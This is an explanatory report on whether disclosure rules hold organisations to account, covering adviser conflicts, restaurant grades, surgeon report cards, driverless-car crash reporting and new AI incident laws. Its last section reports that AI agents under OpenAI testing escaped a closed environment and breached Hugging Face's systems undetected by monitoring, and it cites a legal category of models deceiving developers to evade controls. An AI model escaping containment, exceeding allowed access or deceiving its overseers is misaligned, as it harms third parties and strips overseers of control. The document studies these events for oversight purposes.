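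Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average, advisers with a hidden conflict about $20, and advisers with a disclosed conflict about $24. The clients' own estimates averaged about $14, $17 and $18 respectively. Clients who knew about the conflict did discount the advice, but not by enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration, so disclosure left clients worse off and advisers better off.

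Advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected clients to discount what they said, or because the warning made them feel free to put their own interests first. In later experiments by Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, published in 2013, people trusted an adviser less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they learned of the conflict from someone else or could decide in private.

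The advisers in the coin-jar experiment were strangers who would never meet their clients again. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt reported in 2010 that disclosure was less harmful when participants had experience and advisers had a reputation to protect. In a 2013 experiment, Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped. The coin-jar advisers also could not give up their conflict of interest. When Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers that choice in a study published in 2014, advisers were more likely to avoid a conflict if they would have to disclose it.

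These experiments support disclosure more as a way to discourage conflicts of interest than as a way to help clients cope with them. Disclosure is therefore better suited to commissions that an adviser can refuse than to those built into the job. The experiments don't show how large the effects would be for someone investing their life savings.

### What fraud does to trust, and whether rules repair it

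In December 2008, the FBI arrested Bernard Madoff, whose investment firm had been paying old clients with new clients' money. Client statements showed about $65 billion in total, most of which had never existed. Disclosure had failed at several points. The new inspectors had no power to examine Madoff's auditor, a tiny practice, because Madoff's firm was privately owned. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's business over 16 years but never uncovered the fraud.

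Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker used the locations of Madoff's victims to study how the fraud affected trust. In 2018 they reported that people in communities with more victims withdrew money from other investment advisers and put more into banks. Advisers in those places were also more likely to close. Clients withdrew less from advisers who offered services such as financial planning, perhaps because they knew those advisers better.

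Most of the advisers who lost clients had done nothing wrong. Some extra caution was reasonable, since the fraud showed that regulators could miss an enormous theft, but people in towns where Madoff had no victims had the same reason to be cautious. The difference between places therefore suggests that people were also reacting to what had happened to their neighbours. In 2016, Mariassunta Giannetti and Tracy Yue Wang similarly found that American households held fewer shares, even in honest companies, after a corporate fraud came to light in their state.

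Evidence that disclosure rules restore trust is harder to find. After Madoff's arrest, the SEC required surprise checks on many advisers who hold their clients' money, and Congress let the audit inspectors examine the auditors of private brokers. The study of Madoff's victims does not test whether either change brought clients back.

The closest evidence comes from Europe, where countries adopted new EU rules on company disclosure and market abuse at different times. Hans Christensen, Mark Maffett and Lauren Vollon reported in 2019 that households became more likely to own shares after their country adopted the rules. Greater trust is a plausible explanation, but because the rules came as a package, households may have been responding to tougher action against insider trading rather than to better information. These households were also not recovering from a particular fraud. The study is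 some evidence that securities rules can build confidence among ordinary savers, but it doesn't show whether disclosure alone can restore trust among people whose neighbours were defrauded.

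## When does publishing an organisation's record change its conduct?

Securities laws rely on investors to read company accounts and move their money. Other disclosure laws rely on diners, patients and workers in a similar way. Publishing a named organisation's record can make it accountable in two ways. A bad record may cost the organisation money by driving customers away, or managers may fix problems to protect their reputation even if no customer leaves.

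A study of hospitals in Wisconsin suggests that concern for reputation can be enough to make a hospital improve its care. In 2001 a group of employers published ratings of 24 hospitals, while researchers randomly assigned other hospitals in the state to receive either a private report or none. Judith Hibbard and colleagues found that the publicly rated hospitals did the most to improve care, but their share of patients did not change. The 24 hospitals were all in one part of the state, so they may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results.

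In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil explain why people ignore much published information. People use it if it reaches them when they are making a decision, in a form they understand, and if they care enough to choose differently. For its conduct to change, the organisation must then notice that their choices have changed and find it worthwhile to improve. Their model case was the hygiene grade in a restaurant window, which a diner can read before walking in.

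### Los Angeles grades its restaurants

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results, and the rule took effect in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined the county's inspection records with restaurants' tax payments and with hospital admissions across California. Where restaurants had to display their grades, hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, about 5%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules. Before grading began, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene, but afterwards an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness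 fell by about 20%, compared with the rest of California and with other digestive illnesses.

The fall in illness also supported the finding about scores, because it suggested that kitchens had become cleaner. The scores alone were weaker evidence. Inspectors graded every restaurant in the county at its next inspection, so there was no ungraded group for comparison, and they might have become more lenient once a B could cost an owner thousands of dollars.

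Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it identified.

### An outbreak that looked like a success

Ho and colleagues had accepted the finding for years. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they realised that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect, and they began to doubt the finding. They extended the Californian hospital data from five years to 26 and collected salmonella reports going back to 1964.

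The longer series showed that Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked around 1994 and appeared to come mainly from a single egg ranch. Northern California was largely unaffected. Infections in the south were therefore falling steeply when Los Angeles introduced its grades, and comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades.

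Between 1997 and 1999, reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people fell from 20.0 to 11.8 in Los Angeles. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants, they fell from 20.3 to 11.0. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found the same apparent benefit. When they used those counties as the comparison group and corrected an error in the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles was close to zero.

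Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness had still fallen relative to central and northern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene across southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that this region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline had begun in 1994. Los Angeles also had over 20,000 restaurants to inspect, so any benefit should have appeared gradually, and in Los Angeles first. Handan-Nader and Ho have the better argument. If the grades did affect neighbouring counties, that would also undermine the original study, because it compared Los Angeles with its neighbours.

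The reanalysis did not challenge the findings on revenue and scores. The revenue figures remain good evidence that diners noticed the grades. The rise in scores is harder to interpret without the fall in illness to support it, because inspectors may simply have become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil founded, acknowledges some evidence of growing leniency. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found grade inflation in San Diego and large differences between inspectors in New York.

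The illness claim has nevertheless persisted. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a guide for local policymakers, credits the Los Angeles grades with a 13.1% fall in hospital admissions. That figure comes from a later version of the original analysis, and Ho and colleagues say the later version has the same problems.

### Why surgeons might avoid the sickest patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery in December 1990, and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but statisticians can adjust only for what is in the records, and a surgeon who has examined a patient knows more than the records show.

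Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients whose records look alike. Ninety have a 2% chance of dying after surgery. The other ten are much sicker, and have a 20% chance of dying with surgery and a 40% chance without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, the expected number of deaths is 3.8. If the surgeon turns away the ten sickest, the published death rate falls from 3.8% to 2%, but expected deaths among all 100 patients rise to 5.8.

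Early evidence from New York was encouraging. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the state's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. Eric Peterson and colleagues reported in 1998 that deaths among older bypass patients fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally between 1987 and 1992. But these figures cover only people who had the operation, so we can't tell from them whether the surgery improved or the patients were healthier to begin with.

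In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) avoided this problem by also studying all older Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals can choose whom to operate on but have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states from 1987 to 1994.

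After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than the trend elsewhere would predict. In the version published in 2003, the severity of their illness, measured by hospital spending in the year before admission, fell by roughly 4% to 5%. Surgeons did more bypasses overall, but the extra operations went to healthier people. According to a University of Bristol summary of the 2003 paper, severely ill patients instead received less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. The one clear benefit was that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals. On balance, though, costs rose and patients' health got worse, particularly among the sickest.

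In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

The study's main weakness is that only two states published such reports. If heart care in New York or Pennsylvania was changing for some other reason, the estimated effect of the reports would include that change. The data also end about two years after Pennsylvania's first report, too soon to see whether weak surgeons retrained or gave up the operation. The results are strong evidence that selection can happen, but weaker evidence that these reports did more harm than good in the long run.

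In a randomised trial in Ontario, Jack Tu and colleagues assigned 86 hospital organisations to have their heart-care results published either in January 2004 or 20 months later. They reported in 2009 that early publication had not significantly improved the overall measures of care. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack were about 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group, but this result only just reached statistical significance and was one of several outcomes measured.

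In a 2018 review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, David Metcalfe and colleagues found 12 studies on publishing healthcare providers' performance data that met their standards. Publication seemed to make little or no difference to which providers patients chose or to what providers did, though it may have slightly improved some patients' health. The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low and considered it an inadequate basis for policy.

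### Naming employers that break safety rules

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, inspects less than 1% of workplaces each year. In May 2009 it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a threshold of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. OSHA did not announce the threshold. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications.

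*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this threshold as a natural experiment to study what happened afterwards at nearby workplaces in the same industry as the employers OSHA had penalised.

According to Johnson's 2017 draft, crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points, because the regional offices did not follow the rule consistently. Inspectors later found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within five kilometres of an employer just above the threshold than at those near one just below it. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the estimated effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. The average without a release was about 2.4, so this is a 73% reduction. Earlier research found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 28% to 48%.

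Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. An earlier draft gave a figure of 40 or more, based on workplaces within five kilometres, so the exact number shouldn't carry much weight. Either figure would make press releases an inexpensive way to improve compliance.

The design is among the strongest in this field. Employers did not know the threshold, and there was no suspicious cluster of penalties just below it. Johnson found no effect at made-up thresholds or in other industries nearby. OSHA sees violations only at workplaces it inspects, and Johnson explains in an appendix how publicity could change which workplaces it inspects, for example by prompting workers to complain. But the results were almost the same for inspections OSHA had planned in advance.

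The size of the effect is less certain. Only about a quarter of the employers just above the threshold got a release they would not otherwise have had, so the calculation multiplies any error by about four. Near employers just above the threshold, the draft reports 47% fewer inspections prompted by a death or by an accident that put several workers in hospital. If press releases alone caused that difference, each one would have prevented more accidents than normally happened in the area. Accidents may well have fallen, but probably by less than the estimate implies.

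Employers seem to have been worried about how their workers would react to the publicity. Compliance improved where unions were strong, even at workplaces without a union, but not where unions were weak. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the decline of unions and local newspapers might make such publicity less effective.

### Putting mine safety in company accounts

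An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Congress then required publicly traded mining companies to include their safety citations and deaths in their financial reports. Anyone could already look up these records on a government website, so the law changed only where they appeared.

Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines owned by listed companies with other mines. They reported in 2017 that the law had reduced citations by 11% and injuries by 13%. Labour productivity also fell, which is a cost but suggests that managers changed how people worked rather than just improving the paperwork.

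The disaster complicates this comparison because Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, and regulators and the press may have started paying more attention to other listed companies at the same time. Mine operators also report their own injuries, and may have reported fewer. This is less of a concern because the law did not require companies to tell investors about non-fatal injuries, so they had little to gain by hiding them.

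### Telling customers about their drinking water

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Utilities that serve at least 10,000 people must mail it to each customer, while smaller ones can use cheaper methods, such as printing it in a newspaper. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead used this difference to study 517 Massachusetts water systems from 1990 to 2003.

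The mailed reports reduced total violations by an estimated 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Large utilities might have improved faster anyway, since they have more engineers and can borrow more easily. Comparing only utilities just above and just below 10,000 customers would be more convincing, but a single state has few of them.

Utilities also take their own water samples, so they can game the results. Under the rules of the time, a large system broke the standard for coliform bacteria if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. A utility with three positives among 40 samples was over the limit, at 7.5%. If it took 20 more samples and all were clean, its rate fell to 5% and it complied, though the water was no cleaner. In 2009, Bennear, Katrina Jessoe and Olmstead reported strong evidence that Massachusetts utilities did this. If the practice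 became more common after the mailings began, some of the improvement was not real.

### Comparing the cases

| Published record | Who collects the data | A way to look better without improving | Who can react | Best estimate of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | County inspectors | Hope for a lenient inspector | Diners | Scores up 5%, but no good evidence of less illness |
| Surgeons' death rates | Hospitals and state officials | Refuse the sickest patients | Patients and the doctors who refer them | Healthier patients got surgery, and the sickest did worse |
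| Press releases on violations | Federal inspectors | Bargain the penalty down | Workers and unions | 73% fewer violations nearby |
| Mine safety in accounts | Federal inspectors and mine operators | Contest citations or under-report injuries | Investors | 11% fewer citations and 13% fewer injuries |
| Drinking-water reports | The utilities | Take extra samples | Customers | 30% to 44% fewer violations |

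Publishing an organisation's record can evidently change its conduct even when customers can't switch. Water companies' violations fell, although most households can't choose another supplier. Diners can switch more easily than almost any other customers, but the evidence that restaurant grades protected their health did not hold up. In the more successful cases, the audience had some other way to put pressure on managers. Workers can demand better conditions, investors can sell their shares, and angry residents can complain to the town council.

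Putting information where people will see it also helps, as Fung, Graham and Weil argued. Mining companies' safety records had been online for years before they appeared in company accounts. San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores were already public, but when the review site Yelp began showing them, people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received a warning were also less likely to receive another.

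Organisations can't always be relied on to publish their own records. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that after Maricopa County in Arizona made restaurant grades voluntary in 2011, only 58% of inspections led to a grade appearing online. In theory, restaurants should publish their grades, since customers will assume the worst about any that don't.

Independent inspectors make gaming harder, but they don't prevent it if they have reasons to be generous. They also don't help much when the people being measured can choose their cases, as surgeons can. Self-reported data, such as hospitals' counts of staff incident reports, are the most vulnerable to gaming.

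One remedy is to choose a measure that covers the people an organisation might turn away. Pennsylvania later began publishing hospitals' results for heart attack patients as well as for bypass surgery. A surgeon can still improve the bypass figures by refusing to operate on a very sick heart attack patient, but if that patient dies in the same hospital, the death counts in the heart attack figures.

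## What has crash reporting shown for driverless cars?

American companies that make or run driverless cars have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021, years before developers of general-purpose AI models had similar duties. The cars' cameras and sensors record much of what happens in a crash, so investigators depend less on someone admitting a mistake than they do in a hospital, though they still need the company to hand over the recording.

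### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued its reporting order in June 2021. It served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride services, according to Inside Global Tech (2021). NHTSA's acting head said that gathering the data would "help instill public confidence" in federal oversight.

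The order covers two kinds of technology. Driver assistance, known as Level 2, can steer and control speed, but a human has to watch the road at all times. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some conditions. The rules for automated systems also apply to test cars with a human monitor on board.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the rules now in force. A company has to report a crash if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The deadline runs from when the company hears about the crash:

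| Result of the crash | Original order, 2021 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | One day | Five days |
| Air bag deployed | One day | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | One day | Five days, automated systems only |
| Lesser damage | Monthly, automated systems only | Monthly, automated systems only, if damage exceeds $1,000 or the car crashed alone or hit something |

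A 2023 amendment had already moved some less serious crashes to a five-day deadline (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), NHTSA explains that it dropped the one-day deadline altogether because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. The 2025 version of the order also ended most duplicate reports and the duty to file a report in months with no crashes.

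The order now names 106 companies. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The current version lasts until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month for anyone to download. They include the company's name, the car's model, the month of the crash, the road conditions and, unless the company objects, a written account of what happened.

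### Why the counts can't rank companies

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many cars they run or how far the cars drive. Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose three companies have the following crashes, all of a kind they must report:

| Company | Miles driven | Crashes | Crashes it hears about | Reports | Reports per million miles | True crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
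| A | 20 million | 40 | All | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 million | 10 | All | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 10 million | 50 | One in ten | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |

A newspaper that counted reports would call Company A the most dangerous, though it is the safest. Dividing reports by miles driven puts A and B in the right order, but C still looks safest because it misses most of its own crashes.

Company C's problem is common in driver assistance. Private owners drive most of these cars, and many can't send crash data to the manufacturer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. In the first data release, in June 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes and Honda for 90. Tesla had a large fleet that transmitted crash data automatically, so these figures could not show which company's system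 was safer.

Ford learned of one fatal crash, in San Antonio, two weeks later from a social media post, and of another, in Philadelphia, after a month, when NTSB investigators called. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, wants any company with the technology to monitor its cars to be required to look for crashes. NHTSA declined to change the rule, pointing out that companies must already act on information from any source (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). But a carmaker that collects no crash data will often have nothing to report, so the rule still rewards carmakers for not collecting it.

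The reporting thresholds also differ. Companies must report lesser crashes for automated systems but not for driver assistance, and these crashes make up almost half of the reports on automated systems. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated systems and 3,704 on driver assistance, although driver assistance is installed on millions of cars and automated systems on far fewer. Comparisons with ordinary drivers are harder still, because data on their crashes come mostly from police records, and NHTSA has estimated that about 60% of crashes that only damage property are never reported to the police.

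Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three things confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account. The written account is the most serious loss. If a human driver hit a driverless car from behind, for example, it might be the only part of the report that shows the driverless car had braked hard for a plastic bag. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

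NHTSA answers that the order is an early-warning system for defects, was never meant to produce a scorecard, and that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. This defence is reasonable for driver assistance, where a manufacturer may not know how far owners drive with the system on, but weak for robotaxi companies, which know how far their cars have gone and could add one number to a monthly filing. The Office of Management and Budget lists a separate planned rule that would identify ways to track the safety of automated driving, which may lead to mileage reporting.

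### From sixteen crashes to a recall

The order has worked better as an early warning. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a company testing driverless cars in Texas, after identifying 16 crashes. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to stop for slow ones and hit objects sticking into the lane, even though each had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles to update their software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

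Only one of the Avride crashes involved an injury, and it was minor. Under NHTSA's older rules, companies report a limited set of claims about deaths and injuries each quarter, and the reports don't identify self-driving cars. The agency would probably have missed most of these crashes under those rules, or heard about them much later.

Avride said its crashes had been falling relative to its mileage. That may be true, but nobody can use the federal data alone to check it or to find out whether the new software made the cars safer.

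### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then, without detecting that she was underneath, it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff briefed city, state and federal officials the next day. Cruise later hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its conduct. According to Cruise's own summary, the firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. Staff never mentioned the dragging aloud. Fortune (2024) reports that a bad connection kept officials from seeing the video in some meetings, and that Cruise sent it to regulators in the following weeks. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)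 reports that some employees had known about the dragging but not told the colleagues giving the briefings, who found out while watching the video with officials.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, disputed this account. According to the programmer Dan Luu's summary of the law firm's report, the DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video, without the dragging. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another government agency. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise soon stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide.

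Cruise had also left the dragging out of its written report to NHTSA. The penalties for its lack of candour came much later. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024. In November 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets it avoid prosecution if it complies. The next month, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding.

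### Was that accountability?

Cruise had to explain itself to officials who could punish it, and they did. The crash-reporting order contributed less to this than the outcome suggests. In its first report to NHTSA, Cruise left out the dragging, which was the worst part of the crash. Cruise did mention it in its 30-day report, as the legal scholar Smith (2024) notes, but California had already suspended the company's permits 22 days after the crash. The crucial evidence came from the car's own video and from officials comparing what Cruise had told each of them.

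The order did help to punish the omission, because it required Cruise to give a written account that prosecutors could later show was false. Cruise was charged with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

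The law firm's review looks lenient beside that charge. The firm criticised Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators in the briefings. The charge does not contradict this, because it concerns a written report, not the briefings. But Smith points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. A company-funded review is a poor substitute for an independent investigator like the NTSB.

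The three payments came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. A company that expected only fines of this size might well risk hiding a bad crash. Losing its permits did Cruise far more harm, and California controlled those permits because companies don't need a federal licence to run driverless cars. The case is therefore good evidence for combining a duty to report with permits that a regulator can suspend, but weak evidence for reporting alone. It also doesn't show that the cover-up ended Cruise, because General Motors had commercial reasons to leave the business anyway.

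### Waymo's crash figures and its freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, publishes the mileage that NHTSA doesn't collect. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 than comparable human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance.

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports it files with NHTSA, so outsiders can check them against the public data. But they have to trust Waymo for the mileage, and the result also depends on how it chose the human drivers for comparison. Insurance claims offer a partial check, because the people making them don't work for Waymo. A 2024 study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Although Waymo helped write the study, favorable definitions alone are unlikely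 to explain so large a difference.

Deaths are too rare to compare with the same confidence. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so only about three deaths would be expected if humans had driven all of Waymo's miles.

An average can also hide a particular danger. On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in the other states where it offered them. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By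 the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

The ban is consistent with the 82% figure, because a car can be much safer than a human driver on most roads and still be unable to handle a row of traffic cones.

Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit at the construction site. The federal order defines a crash as a physical impact, so it didn't require a report. A widely shared video helped draw attention to the car that tried to pass the patrol. In July, NHTSA's head had complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Such interference need not involve a crash either.

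NHTSA has declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. A duty to report every near miss would be hard to define, as the FAA's reviewers found with aircraft. But a company can easily tell whether its car has entered a closed road or blocked an ambulance. A duty to report a short list of such events would have covered the construction closure without flooding the agency with reports of hard braking.

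### Do people trust the cars more?

Surveys give little support to NHTSA's hope that crash data would build confidence. AAA, the American motoring organisation, asks drivers early each year how they feel about riding in a self-driving car. The share who said they were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025.

NHTSA published its first crash data in June 2022, so the reports could have contributed to the jump in fear that followed, but so could news coverage of crashes that people would have heard about anyway. We can't tell from AAA's surveys whether disclosure caused the change, because the question about fear didn't cover whether people had seen the federal data, and the surveys had no comparison group of people who hadn't seen it.

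The Cruise scandal had no visible effect on these figures, since fear was slightly lower three months after the crash than a year earlier. By contrast, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, the share of drivers who were afraid rose from 63% to 73%. A national survey could easily miss a loss of trust in San Francisco, where people shared the streets with Cruise's cars.

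In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,228 American adults in January 2026, 89% said that companies should have to tell regulators about collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety. This doesn't show that reporting makes people trust the companies, since many of them may want the rule because they distrust the companies.

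## What have AI's own reporting rules and disclosures shown so far?

Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, now have reporting duties. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. EU regulators gained the power to enforce the EU's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

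It is too early to measure whether these laws make AI safer, but several incidents in 2026 give some idea of which events the laws cover and how people find out about events they don't cover.

### What the laws require

| Jurisdiction | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
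| New York, from January 2027 | The same definition | 72 hours | A new state oversight office |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office |

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the definitions behind these terms. California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

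- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a person dies or is injured.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers such as an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

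Only the last of these can happen without anyone being harmed, and it doesn't count during a test designed to provoke such deception. The law therefore doesn't cover most near misses. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, California's lawmakers weakened an earlier provision on hacking so that it applies only when physical harm occurs. New York's bill at the time covered events that merely had the potential to cause serious harm, but the final version adopts California's definition.

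The EU's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also leaves out near misses. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that near misses do appear in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI has signed. A company that has a near miss may have to reassess its safety plans, but it doesn't have to tell anyone.

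In California and the EU, the reports go to officials, not the public. California will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first for an American state.

Companies get little protection for reporting. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This is much weaker than the protection NASA's system gives pilots, because the regulator can still act on the report. EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, while California's are capped at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

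### The breach of Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws when run as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some agents got out of the closed test environment, and hundreds then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. They reached some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

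Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about an attack by an autonomous AI system. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it could not identify whose system was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the rest of the timeline. The attack had peaked between July 11 and 13. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on July 19, and on July 20 staff found evidence that their own agents were responsible. OpenAI announced this the next day.

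In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could easily have led readers to conclude that OpenAI had caught the breach itself. Its full report in August showed that the alarm came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis.

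A promise of immunity for staff would not have solved this problem. As far as anyone has shown, no engineer was hiding anything in the week of the attack. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert staff to what the agents were doing, though the company admits that some earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner.

### What the investigators could and couldn't examine

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the breach and invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine how the agents had behaved. Researchers from the nonprofits spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They received about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

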